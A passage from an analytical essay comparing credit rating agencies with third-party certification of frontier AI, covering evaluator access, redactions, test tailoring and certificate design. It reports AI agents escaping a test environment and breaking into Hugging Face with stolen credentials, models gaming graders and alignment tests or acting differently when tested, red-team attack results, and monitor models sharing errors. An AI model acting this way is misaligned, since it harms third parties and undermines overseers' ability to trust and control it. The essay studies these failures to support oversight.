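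An agency founded after the crisis can have an excellent record for all of these reasons. KBRA, formerly Kroll Bond Rating Agency, issued its first rating in July 2011. By the end of 2025 it had assigned 48,123 ratings and lowered 153 of them to default, according to KBRA (2026). More than 99.3% of the securities it initially rated AAA kept that rating over a year. But KBRA had withdrawn about 7% of the 48,123 ratings, and some of the others were only a few months old.

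KBRA has also upgraded ratings nearly four times as often as it has downgraded them. This could mean its initial ratings were cautious, but structured bonds often get safer as borrowers repay, and the economy was mostly strong.

KBRA (2026) reports that defaults on structured products were mainly in commercial mortgage bonds, after the pandemic hurt some types of property. Most of the affected tranches were originally rated BBB or lower. This is some evidence that KBRA ranked those tranches correctly, but much of the pattern is automatic, as it was in 2007, because junior tranches bear losses first.

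### Whether disclosure changed ratings

The effect of disclosure is hard to isolate because many other things changed at the same time. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform law of 2010, exposed rating agencies to more legal risk and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The agencies also had damaged reputations to repair.

In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act. They found that ratings became lower but not more accurate. Agencies gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. An agency that fears blame for missing a default can protect itself by rating all borrowers lower, which makes its record look more cautious without helping investors tell good borrowers from bad ones.

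Competition, by contrast, led to more generous ratings of commercial mortgage bonds, at a time when agencies were publishing performance statistics. In *Competition and Credit Ratings after the Fall* (2018), Sean Flynn and Andra Ghent found that new agencies gave higher ratings than established ones, and that the established agencies became more generous as the newcomers gained market share. Baghai and Becker also found that S&P eased its standards after losing business in this market.

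New agencies had almost no record for investors to check, so disclosure could hardly have restrained them. Disclosure might work better for corporate ratings, where defaults are spread over many years and several agencies rate the same companies, but agencies publish the free histories of these ratings up to a year late. They announce most public downgrades immediately, so the delay mainly affects researchers and small investors who want the whole data set without paying.

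The forms explaining each rating could be more useful than the track records, since they disclose assumptions that could not be tested against past defaults. But disclosing assumptions would not necessarily have prevented the errors of 2006. Banks already had access to S&P's mortgage model and used it to choose loans that would rate well. Investors also need the skill to challenge assumptions, and a reason to.

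### Data access, payment and liability

When an arranger hires an agency to rate a deal, it must now post the information it gives that agency on a website that other registered agencies can use. This disclosure was meant to produce second opinions that the issuer had not paid for. But an agency that wasn't hired earns no fee for its analysis, and publishing a harsh opinion may offend a bank that could hire it for the next deal.

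A more radical proposal would have had a public board, instead of the issuer, choose which agency rated a structured product. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study this system. According to the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, the SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and sent its report to Congress in December 2012. It never adopted the system, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

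Since 2013, the EU has required issuers of structured products to hire at least two rating agencies. This makes it harder to shop for a single lenient rating, but most of the failed mortgage CDOs already had ratings from two agencies.

Attempts to increase the agencies' legal liability had mixed results. Dodd-Frank repealed a rule that had protected them from being sued as experts over ratings quoted in a prospectus. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Because SEC rules required those ratings in prospectuses for some asset-backed bonds, new deals stalled until SEC staff allowed issuers to leave the ratings out.

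S&P settled government claims over its pre-crisis ratings for $1.5 billion in 2015, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in January 2017. Moody's had rated about $5.4 trillion of RMBS and CDOs between 2000 and 2007, so its payment equaled about 1.6 basis points of their face value. S&P had charged as much as 12 basis points to rate a structured deal. Penalties of this size, paid a decade after the ratings, may not outweigh the profit from inflating them.

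### Private credit

Private credit consists of loans that funds and insurers make directly to borrowers, outside the public bond markets. Many US insurers want ratings on these loans because state regulators, unlike federal ones, still use ratings to set capital requirements. Rating agencies often issue private letter ratings for these loans, which only the borrower and selected investors can see. Federal regulations (eCFR) don't require an agency to share the form explaining a rating with anyone who can't see the rating, so outsiders may never learn the assumptions behind a private one.

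The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, compared these private ratings with its own assessments. The figures here come from *Financial Times* articles that the European agency Scope Ratings (2026) submitted to ESMA. US insurers held 2,850 privately rated securities in 2019 and 8,152 in 2023. Private ratings from 2023 were on average 2.74 notches higher than the NAIC's assessments, with a gap of 3 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones. Three notches is the difference between BB, which is below investment grade, and BBB.

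The NAIC also looked at 109 securities that moved from its own assessment to a private rating in 2023. About 80% got a higher grade and only 4% a lower one. Insurers have little reason to buy a rating they expect to be worse, so selection could produce many upgrades even if every agency were honest and not too lenient on average. But the insurers would still hold too little capital if the NAIC's assessments were right.

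KBRA called the study "statistically unsound" and accused Fitch, which had cited it, of misleading the market. Fitch stood by its report, saying that earlier NAIC studies had reached similar conclusions. In May 2025, the NAIC withdrew the study for more editorial work. The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle because the NAIC's assessments could also be wrong, and most of the loans have not yet defaulted or been repaid.

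KBRA says it uses the same methods and staff for private and public ratings. It reports that its private ratings of structured products scored 97.7% on its own measure of stability from 2011 to mid-2025, compared with 96% for its public ones. Stable ratings can result from accurate analysis or from slow monitoring. Moody's ratings of Aaa mortgage bonds were very stable until 2008.

Staffing is another concern. The *Financial Times* reported that Egan-Jones, with about 20 analysts, issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024, or about 180 per analyst. On August 12, 2026, the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones to rate asset-backed and government securities, but left in place its existing registrations to rate companies, insurers and financial institutions. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to be able to address any concerns.

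In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund warned that if insurers' loans were wrongly classified as investment grade, losses in a downturn could be much larger than expected. That month, the Bank for International Settlements warned that private loan ratings might be systematically inflated. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners voted in August 2024 to let its staff challenge ratings they considered unreasonable, but the January 2026 start date was delayed, according to KBRA.

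On April 16, 2026, ESMA asked for evidence on how people use private ratings and ratings that go only to a restricted group of subscribers, why they need them and what risks they create (ESMA, *Call for Evidence*, 2026). MFA, a trade group for fund managers, replied that borrowers need confidentiality and that investors use private ratings in addition to their own analysis. The Loan Market Association (LMA) and a group of private placement investors also defended confidentiality, but LMA (2026) said clearer rules would help.

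Agencies could publish default rates for private ratings separately, by type of loan and year of issue, without naming any borrower. This would still protect private companies, which reasonably do not want competitors to see their finances. The defense that investors do their own analysis is weaker for insurers, because a rating can reduce their capital requirements even if they ignore it when deciding whether to lend.

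The large agencies are now competing to rate private credit. Moody's *4Q25 Prepared Remarks* report that its revenue from private-credit ratings grew by nearly 60% in 2025. Moody's was the only agency to rate that year's largest private-credit CLO, a $1.5 billion security backed by a pool of company loans.

### AAA bonds backed by data centers

Data-center owners can borrow against their buildings and rent. Bonds backed by data centers have been common only since about 2018, so no agency yet has a ten-year record of rating them. KBRA (2026) lists data centers, fiber networks and music royalties among the newer types of collateral it has begun to cover.

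An AAA rating on the senior tranche of such a bond could be reasonable. The tenants are often large technology companies on long leases. If a building worth $1 billion backs $500 million of AAA debt, its value has to fall by half before the AAA holders lose principal, assuming they can sell the building without large costs.

It is hard to estimate how likely such a fall is. A few companies account for much of the demand for data centers, and new chips or a drop in AI spending could make many older buildings less valuable at the same time. Pooling ten data centers in ten states does little to reduce that risk. Years of on-time rent payments would not reveal it, since most of the leases would not yet have come up for renewal.

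An agency can still test its rating by calculating what happens if several tenants leave and new ones pay much less. Suppose each building in a pool earns $100 million a year and owes $60 million in debt payments. If half of the tenants leave and their replacements pay 40% as much, average income falls to $70 million, which still covers the debt payments. If every tenant is replaced at that lower rent, it falls to $40 million, leaving a $20 million shortfall. The rating therefore depends on how likely the tenants are to leave together, and investors can look for that assumption in the SEC's form.

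## Where the comparison with AI certification holds and where it fails

AI certification is a third party's statement that an AI system or its developer meets a safety standard. People who certify the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems face many of the conditions that misled the agencies rating mortgage bonds. Each product is new, its seller picks the tester and knows many of the tests, and one flaw can affect many products at once. But AI failures differ from defaults, and a few of the differences make a certifier's job easier.

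### Who tests frontier AI now

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, listed as its outside testers the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave its testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidate.

AI developers promised outside evaluators much deeper access after a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to break into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". That month, six companies signed a White House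 accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The six are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also have until January 31, 2027, to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor hired in December could therefore start a month before it has a standard to audit against, and the company being audited will write that standard. Rating agencies at least had their own rating scales before they took on a deal.

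Two arrangements from the fall of 2026 show how much the terms vary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes one involving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes the other in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
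| Staff | Six METR employees | Transluce employees whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, on terms similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models and some internal tests for problems such as deception; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but it can require redactions in preset categories and decides what falls within them | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

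Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names three organizations besides Transluce: Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR. Apollo is sending six people for four months.

Critics told NPR that OpenAI's program falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

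### Short histories

A typical subprime pool took in no new loans after its deal closed, so an agency could watch the same loans for years, whereas an AI developer may change its system every few weeks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model, the software around it changes, and people use it differently.

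Reviews can take longer than that. On November 5, 2026, METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's August risk report. The review concerned the models Anthropic had on July 15, almost four months earlier.

Frequent replacement also reduces the chance that a hidden flaw will be discovered while a model is in use. Suppose a model fails badly only under conditions that have a 5% chance of arising in any year. If its developer replaces it after six months, the chance that those conditions will arise during its use is only about 2.5%. The next model may have the same flaw and would start with no record of failure. In this respect AI is harder to certify than mortgage bonds were, although a certifier can learn something from a developer's earlier models if the new one resembles them.

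### Developers who choose their testers

Payment is a weaker source of bias in some of these arrangements than it was for the rating agencies. Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But commercial testing of AI products is less strict. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay based partly on industry interviews, reports that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might evaluate, and that the field has no shared rules on conflicts of interest.

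The need for access can create the same pressure as fees, even for a nonprofit. An evaluator of frontier models needs access to the few companies that build them, and it may worry that a harsh report will get it left out of the next round. Brundage and his coauthors found that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several of these authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, so they know the contracts well but also have an interest in a larger role for auditors.

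METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence against this worry. In the original version of a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic gave METR more access that October, and METR disagreed again in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A bank in 2006 would probably have dropped a rating agency over a milder disagreement. But this evidence comes from one evaluator and one developer, at a time when AI companies were under unusual public pressure to accept scrutiny.

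However, outsiders could not check most of METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment, much as investors without loan data relied on a rating.

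The evaluators won a right that investors in structured products lacked. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. Before 2007, banks could shop secretly for a favorable opinion. Disclosing refusals and redactions makes that harder for an AI developer, but only if the developer gives the evaluator access in the first place.

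An evaluator also depends on what a developer's employees are willing to say. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said he was told the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", and replied that talking to METR was the job. Balesni believed all three were fired for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

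OpenAI, by contrast, said an investigation had found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specifics or connect the firings to METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was her access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and had failed to remove on request.

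The public evidence does not settle which account is right. In a joint letter, the three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did include METR in its November program, so it has not ended that work. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking freely to evaluators, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Michalek faced similar pressure at Moody's, where banks asked to have him taken off their deals. In AI evaluation, the evaluators' sources inside the company can face pressure too.

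### Systems trained for the test

Banks ran pools of loans through S&P's model before submitting them and replaced the loans it flagged. AI developers can do something similar with public tests. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found 27 model versions that Meta had tested privately on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If the scores of 27 equally good models have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will overstate the model's quality by about 20 points on average. A developer that publishes only that score misleads readers without changing any model.

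Training can also fit a model to its tests without anyone intending it. Developers reward a model for answers that score well, and the easiest way to score well may differ from what they wanted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI that found models can increasingly favor the grader's preferences over users' instructions during this training. Companies' alignment tests measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether good results on these tests mean only that training taught the models to game them.

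OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit. But suppose a model has 100 serious flaws and an assessor finds 20 of them. If the developer fixes only those 20, repeating the same test will find nothing, although the other 80 remain. A new test that also detects one flaw in five would find about 16 of them.

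This condition holds at least as strongly for AI as it did for mortgages. A developer can train a model to do well on an evaluation, whereas a bank could choose better-looking loans but could not train borrowers to do well on S&P's model. Access to a model during training should help evaluators with this problem, and Apollo plans to examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert attempts to control them.

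### Shared flaws

Fathom's essay notes that the same model can be behind a customer service line, a clinical tool and a loan application system. A certifier could approve all three products after examining each one, and a flaw in the shared model could still cause them to fail together. CDOs had a similar weakness when they held bonds from many mortgage pools that all depended on house prices.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

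These were mostly ordinary test questions, and a shared mistake on one of them is far from a catastrophe. Evidence more relevant to safety comes from a red-teaming competition, in which people try to make AI systems misbehave. Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 that participants launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents and made them violate their policies more than 60,000 times. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

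Shared errors matter most when one system is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a company uses a second model to check the first, and each misses 5% of dangerous requests. If their errors are independent, both miss a request 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula for two bonds defaulting together gives

0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.6%

which is more than ten times as often. (The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues measured is not a correlation of this kind, so it cannot be put into the formula.) Certifiers that use AI to grade AI have the same problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

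The human testers overlap too. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR and Apollo were already testing OpenAI's models in 2025. A mistake in METR's methods could affect its conclusions about both companies. Similarly, having three rating agencies gave investors little protection in 2007 because the agencies made similar assumptions.

### Failures that are harder to define and count

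A bond defaults when its issuer misses a payment the contract requires. People can dispute borderline cases, but investors, agencies and courts usually agree on whether the issuer paid. AI certifiers often have no similar agreement on what counts as failure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she works with the client to define a good result "a hundred percent of the time". This can produce a test that suits the product, but it also lets the company being tested help decide what counts as passing.

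California's frontier AI law broadly defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to assessing catastrophic risk under that definition. But a certifier cannot wait for such an incident, so it has to look for warning signs, which are much less clear. METR's disagreement with Anthropic was over a warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Without an agreed definition of warning signs, certification is harder and certifiers' errors are harder to prove.

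AI certifiers will find it much harder than rating agencies did to learn from their worst mistakes. Mortgage losses were slow to appear but easy to add up afterward. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen only once, leave investigators unsure of its cause, or destroy the records and institutions they would need. Even evidence from normal operation can be ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

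AI certifiers can learn from smaller incidents. METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in in late August, within about two months of OpenAI's disclosure. Investigators could find out what the agents did because the incident was limited and OpenAI still had the evidence. Such reports are useful, but they depend on a developer noticing the incident and letting someone investigate.

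### Running the test again

The greatest advantage an AI certifier has over a rating agency is that it can run the system again. An agency that wanted to know how subprime borrowers would behave in a housing crash had to wait for one, and a five-year record on 3,000 bonds took five years to collect. An AI certifier might run 3,000 trials in a day. It can also create dangerous situations to test the system, such as giving an agent stolen passwords in a closed environment to see whether it uses them.

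Those trials support a general claim only if they resemble real use. All 3,000 could share an unrealistic setup, just as 3,000 mortgage bonds could all reflect the same decade of rising house prices. The setup matters a great deal for AI agents. OpenAI advises outside evaluators that the software connecting a model to its tools can change how the model performs and recovers from mistakes. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said better connecting software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A certifier that tests a model with one set of tools therefore learns little about how it behaves with another.

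An AI agent can also face far more situations than anyone can test. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that an outside auditor may therefore be able to test only small parts of an agent and then judge whether the whole is "probably safe to use". Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Despite these problems, being able to rerun a system makes certification easier, especially for failures whose triggers the certifier can guess. Rerunning helps little with triggers that no one has thought of.

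Developers can still hide things from an evaluator who has only the access they choose to give. Brundage and his coauthors propose four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the developer. They think the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. As of January 2026, the best existing practice had reached only the lowest level, although the access METR has since gained at Anthropic may go further. Rating agencies had a simpler remedy for false loan files, since they could have checked a sample against property registers.

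### No market price, and no choice for bystanders

The ABX index showed trouble in subprime bonds months before most of the downgrades. AI safety has no comparable market indicator. A developer's share price reflects its sales, its costs and many other things, so a fall is weak evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous. The price might hardly move if others would bear most of the harm.

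Insurance premiums could eventually provide part of the missing market signal, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But Fathom's essay says that no one has settled whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the system is liable when a certified system causes harm, which leaves insurers with little basis for pricing policies. Premiums are also a poor signal of the risk of catastrophes too large for the insurer to cover. Without a market signal, a certifier can be wrong for longer before anyone outside has a reason to notice.

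People who bought mortgage bonds had chosen to rely on the ratings, or had hired someone who did. They could refuse to buy, demand more interest or stop trusting the agency. Hugging Face did not choose to rely on OpenAI's safety testing before OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The 2008 crash also hurt many bystanders, but with AI, bystanders could be the main victims. This weakens the reputation argument, because customers who are happy with a product that harms other people have little reason to leave, and a certifier that approved it may lose hardly any business.

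Bystanders can still act through governments, courts and the press. Altman promised evaluators more access only after the Hugging Face break-in had shaken the industry. The reaction to the break-in gave developers a reason to accept outside scrutiny even without customers leaving, but it followed a failure that was visible and fairly small. Certification is harder when it depends on public anger instead of customers' choices, because the anger usually comes after the harm.

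### Failures that happen every day

Most AI failures, such as a chatbot giving wrong information or a claims system rejecting a valid claim, are unlike a housing crash. If a product makes one serious error in every 10,000 uses and people use it 100,000 times a day, it will make about ten serious errors a day. A certifier with access to complaints and a sample of the records can estimate the error rate within weeks, compare products and withdraw approval from a bad one. Ordinary product certification suits these failures reasonably well, and there is much more data on them than on corporate defaults.

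The mortgage comparison applies to rare failures with a shared cause, such as a new attack that works on many models or a tendency that appears only when agents gain access to something their developers never tested. Millions of successful uses provide little evidence about these failures, for the same reason that a clean record provided little evidence about mortgage bonds. A certificate with a single grade for both kinds of failure could therefore rest on strong evidence about everyday errors but almost none about the catastrophes people most want to prevent.

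## Certifying an AI system without a track record

A certifier that cannot wait years for a track record can still avoid many of the rating agencies' mistakes. Each of the seven steps below addresses a different mistake. For example, suppose a developer wants a certificate for Mason 3, a fictional AI agent that maintains software on companies' servers. The main danger is that Mason will find and use a password it has no permission to use, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

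### Limit what the certificate claims

S&P told investors that AAA meant the same on a mortgage bond as on a corporate bond, although it had decades of defaults to study only for corporate bonds. Mason's certificate should cover only what the certifier tested:

> Mason 3, with version 8 of its tools, may work unsupervised on its owner's test servers. In the certifier's tests, it used a password without permission in fewer than 1% of runs.

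This leaves out the quality of Mason's code, its use on servers that hold customers' data, and Mason 4.

Narrow certificates are expensive because the developer needs another one for every new use. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that even a basic audit of a frontier system would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Customers may also ignore a certificate's limits and remember only that Mason has one. Leaving out an overall grade would make this mistake less likely but wouldn't prevent it.

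### State how much the tests could have detected

The AAA grade depended on very small probabilities that the agencies had too little data to estimate. An AI certifier should publish, with each result, how likely its tests were to find a problem if one existed.

Suppose the certifier runs Mason 100 times in each of 30 scenarios that the developer already knows, and Mason never misuses a password. If all 3,000 runs were independent, the certifier could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1%. But Mason may behave much the same way every time it meets the same scenario. In that case the certifier effectively has only 30 independent tests, and as many as 9.5% of similar scenarios could still cause a failure.

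The certifier can also test its tests. A separate team trains 20 copies of Mason to misuse passwords under some hidden condition, and the certifier catches 14 of them. If it initially saw a 10% chance that the real Mason had a flaw of this kind, and its tests raise no false alarms, the chance after a clean result is

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3%

Building the copies takes time, and the developer has to let outsiders retrain its model. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, so the tests would probably catch fewer than 70% of real flaws.

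Brundage and colleagues describe an audit that would cost perhaps $1 million or more. It could detect cherry-picked test results, but not undisclosed training runs or a long effort to conceal something.

### Ask what single event would cause many failures

No one at the rating agencies had the job of working out what a fall in house prices would do to CDOs. An AI certifier should have someone work out what a flaw in a shared model would do to the products it has approved. Suppose it has approved 40 products, and 25 of them, including Mason, use the same underlying model. An average of one failure a year could mean one product failing every year, or all 25 failing at once every 25 years, in which case the certifier's record would usually look perfect.

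The certifier lists events that could cause many failures, such as a new attack on the shared model, a tampered software update, or a mistake in its own password tests. It then requires a safeguard that works even if Mason misbehaves, such as blocking Mason from computers outside its owner's network. The safeguard makes Mason less useful, and the developer has to reveal which suppliers it relies on.

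In 2005, Lehman's scenarios already included a national fall in house prices, so it was not an event that could not be listed because no one had thought of it.

### Hold back some tests

S&P licensed its mortgage model to the banks whose bonds it rated, so the banks could choose loans to suit the model. To prevent similar tailoring, the certifier of the AI system Mason keeps 20 test scenarios secret and runs each one 100 times. Mason uses a password without permission in 12 of the 2,000 runs, or 0.6%, always after finding it in an old log file. The familiar scenarios had made Mason look safer than it was, but it still passes because the rate is below the 1% limit.

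The certifier should tell the developer about the log files, because customers are at risk until the developer fixes the flaw. The certifier then has to replace that scenario, since the developer might fix only that case and leave similar ones. Keeping a supply of secret tests therefore takes constant skilled work.

Developers can reasonably object that they cannot challenge a test they have never seen. Brundage and colleagues would let them correct factual errors at set points and take disputes to arbitration. Developers would promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant marker text in the tests to help detect later whether a model had been trained on them.

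### Retest old certificates when the method improves

Four months later, the certifier discovers that agents take more shortcuts on long tasks, so it lengthens its runs from 20 minutes to eight hours. In the longer runs, Mason misuses a password in 46 of 2,000 runs, or 2.3%. Mason is no worse than before, but it no longer meets the 1% limit. The certifier lowers the certificate from unsupervised to supervised use, so a person must now approve every login. It publishes both results, their dates and the reason for the change. S&P, by contrast, usually left old ratings unchanged when it changed its model.

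If an eight-hour run costs $20, 2,000 runs on each of 40 products cost $1.6 million. The certifier could start with 200 runs per product, for a total of $160,000. If runs are independent, 200 runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one failure in an agent as risky as Mason.

The developer will complain that the certifier changed the rules after Mason passed. Customers who bought Mason to work overnight will need someone awake to approve its logins. A short grace period could reduce the disruption, but leaving the old result in place would mislead new customers about a risk the certifier already knows of.

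### Fund monitoring separately

S&P charged a separate fee for surveillance but still used surveillance analysts to rate new deals, so a separate fee is not enough to keep staff on monitoring. An outside body should hold the money for monitoring Mason and release it only for that purpose. The monitoring team should also be able to lower a certificate without permission from the people who issued it.

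Each month, the team checks 1,000 randomly chosen sessions that Mason ran on customers' servers. If Mason misuses a password in 0.5% of sessions, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one case. The main difficulty is privacy, because the records may contain customers' confidential code. Customers who agree to share them may also be unusually careful, which would make Mason look safer than it is.

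Monitoring fees could create a new conflict of interest. Tech Policy Press notes that many organizations that assess AI are small, which puts them at risk of depending financially on the companies whose products they test.

### Set an expiry date and conditions for withdrawal

S&P's surveillance group for mortgage bonds could downgrade a bond only after it had suffered losses. Mason's certificate expires after six months, and the certifier must suspend it sooner if:

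- the developer replaces the underlying model or gives Mason new tools;
- the developer stops providing monitoring data;
- Mason gets into a computer outside its owner's network.

Brundage and colleagues call a similar arrangement "live certification". A certificate would list the assumptions behind it, and the auditor would flag or downgrade it when one of them changed. Aviation and information security already have such rules, but for AI there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review.

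Two reviews a year, at $300,000 to $600,000 each, would cost up to $1.2 million, which a large developer could afford more easily than a small one. Suspension could also interrupt services that customers depend on, so a certifier may be reluctant to suspend. Setting the conditions for suspension in advance gives it less room to delay.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

These steps work only if the certifier is willing to report bad results. Some of the best evidence on how to encourage this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required highly polluting plants to file yearly audits. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. An audit often cost less than taking the pollution readings would have, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

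Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit, compared with the average of 24,000 rupees that plants under the old system reported paying.
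- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit on particles emitted by their boilers, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

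Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system. Plants under the new system also polluted less, and the reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, brought benefits of $7,300.

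The experiment introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay helped. The effects might also fade over periods longer than two years, for instance if the people doing back-checks began to collude with auditors.

Back-checks worked because the engineers could measure a plant's true emissions within days. If that had taken ten years, no one could have based an auditor's second-year pay on the results. A back-check on an AAA rating would have had to wait for a housing crash. Someone could have repeated the agency's calculations sooner and caught the AAA tranches that S&P made larger than its own model supported, but that would not have revealed that the model's correlations were too low.

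A second team could likewise rerun ten of Mason's 50 scenarios within two weeks. This would show whether the certifier had run the tests honestly, but not whether it had chosen the right scenarios.

### Who should choose and pay the certifier

Proposals for AI differ in how far they would move away from the rating agencies' issuer-pays model.

| Proposal | Who chooses the certifier | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
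| Private audits with safeguards | Usually the developer | The developer for now, perhaps later an insurer, a regulator or an industry levy |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer |
| Mandatory liability insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premiums |
| Public testing | The government | Taxpayers and the industry |

#### Private audits with safeguards

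Brundage and colleagues propose eight principles for auditing frontier developers. Auditors would cover four types of risk, from deliberate misuse to social harms such as addiction, and examine the whole company instead of a single model. They would state their level of assurance, have deep and secure access, and be independent experts. They would keep their findings current, use rigorous methods and report clearly.

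The proposal leaves open who should pay auditors, but it includes a goal of making progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Until then, auditors would disclose conflicts of interest and avoid relying on any one client for much of their income.

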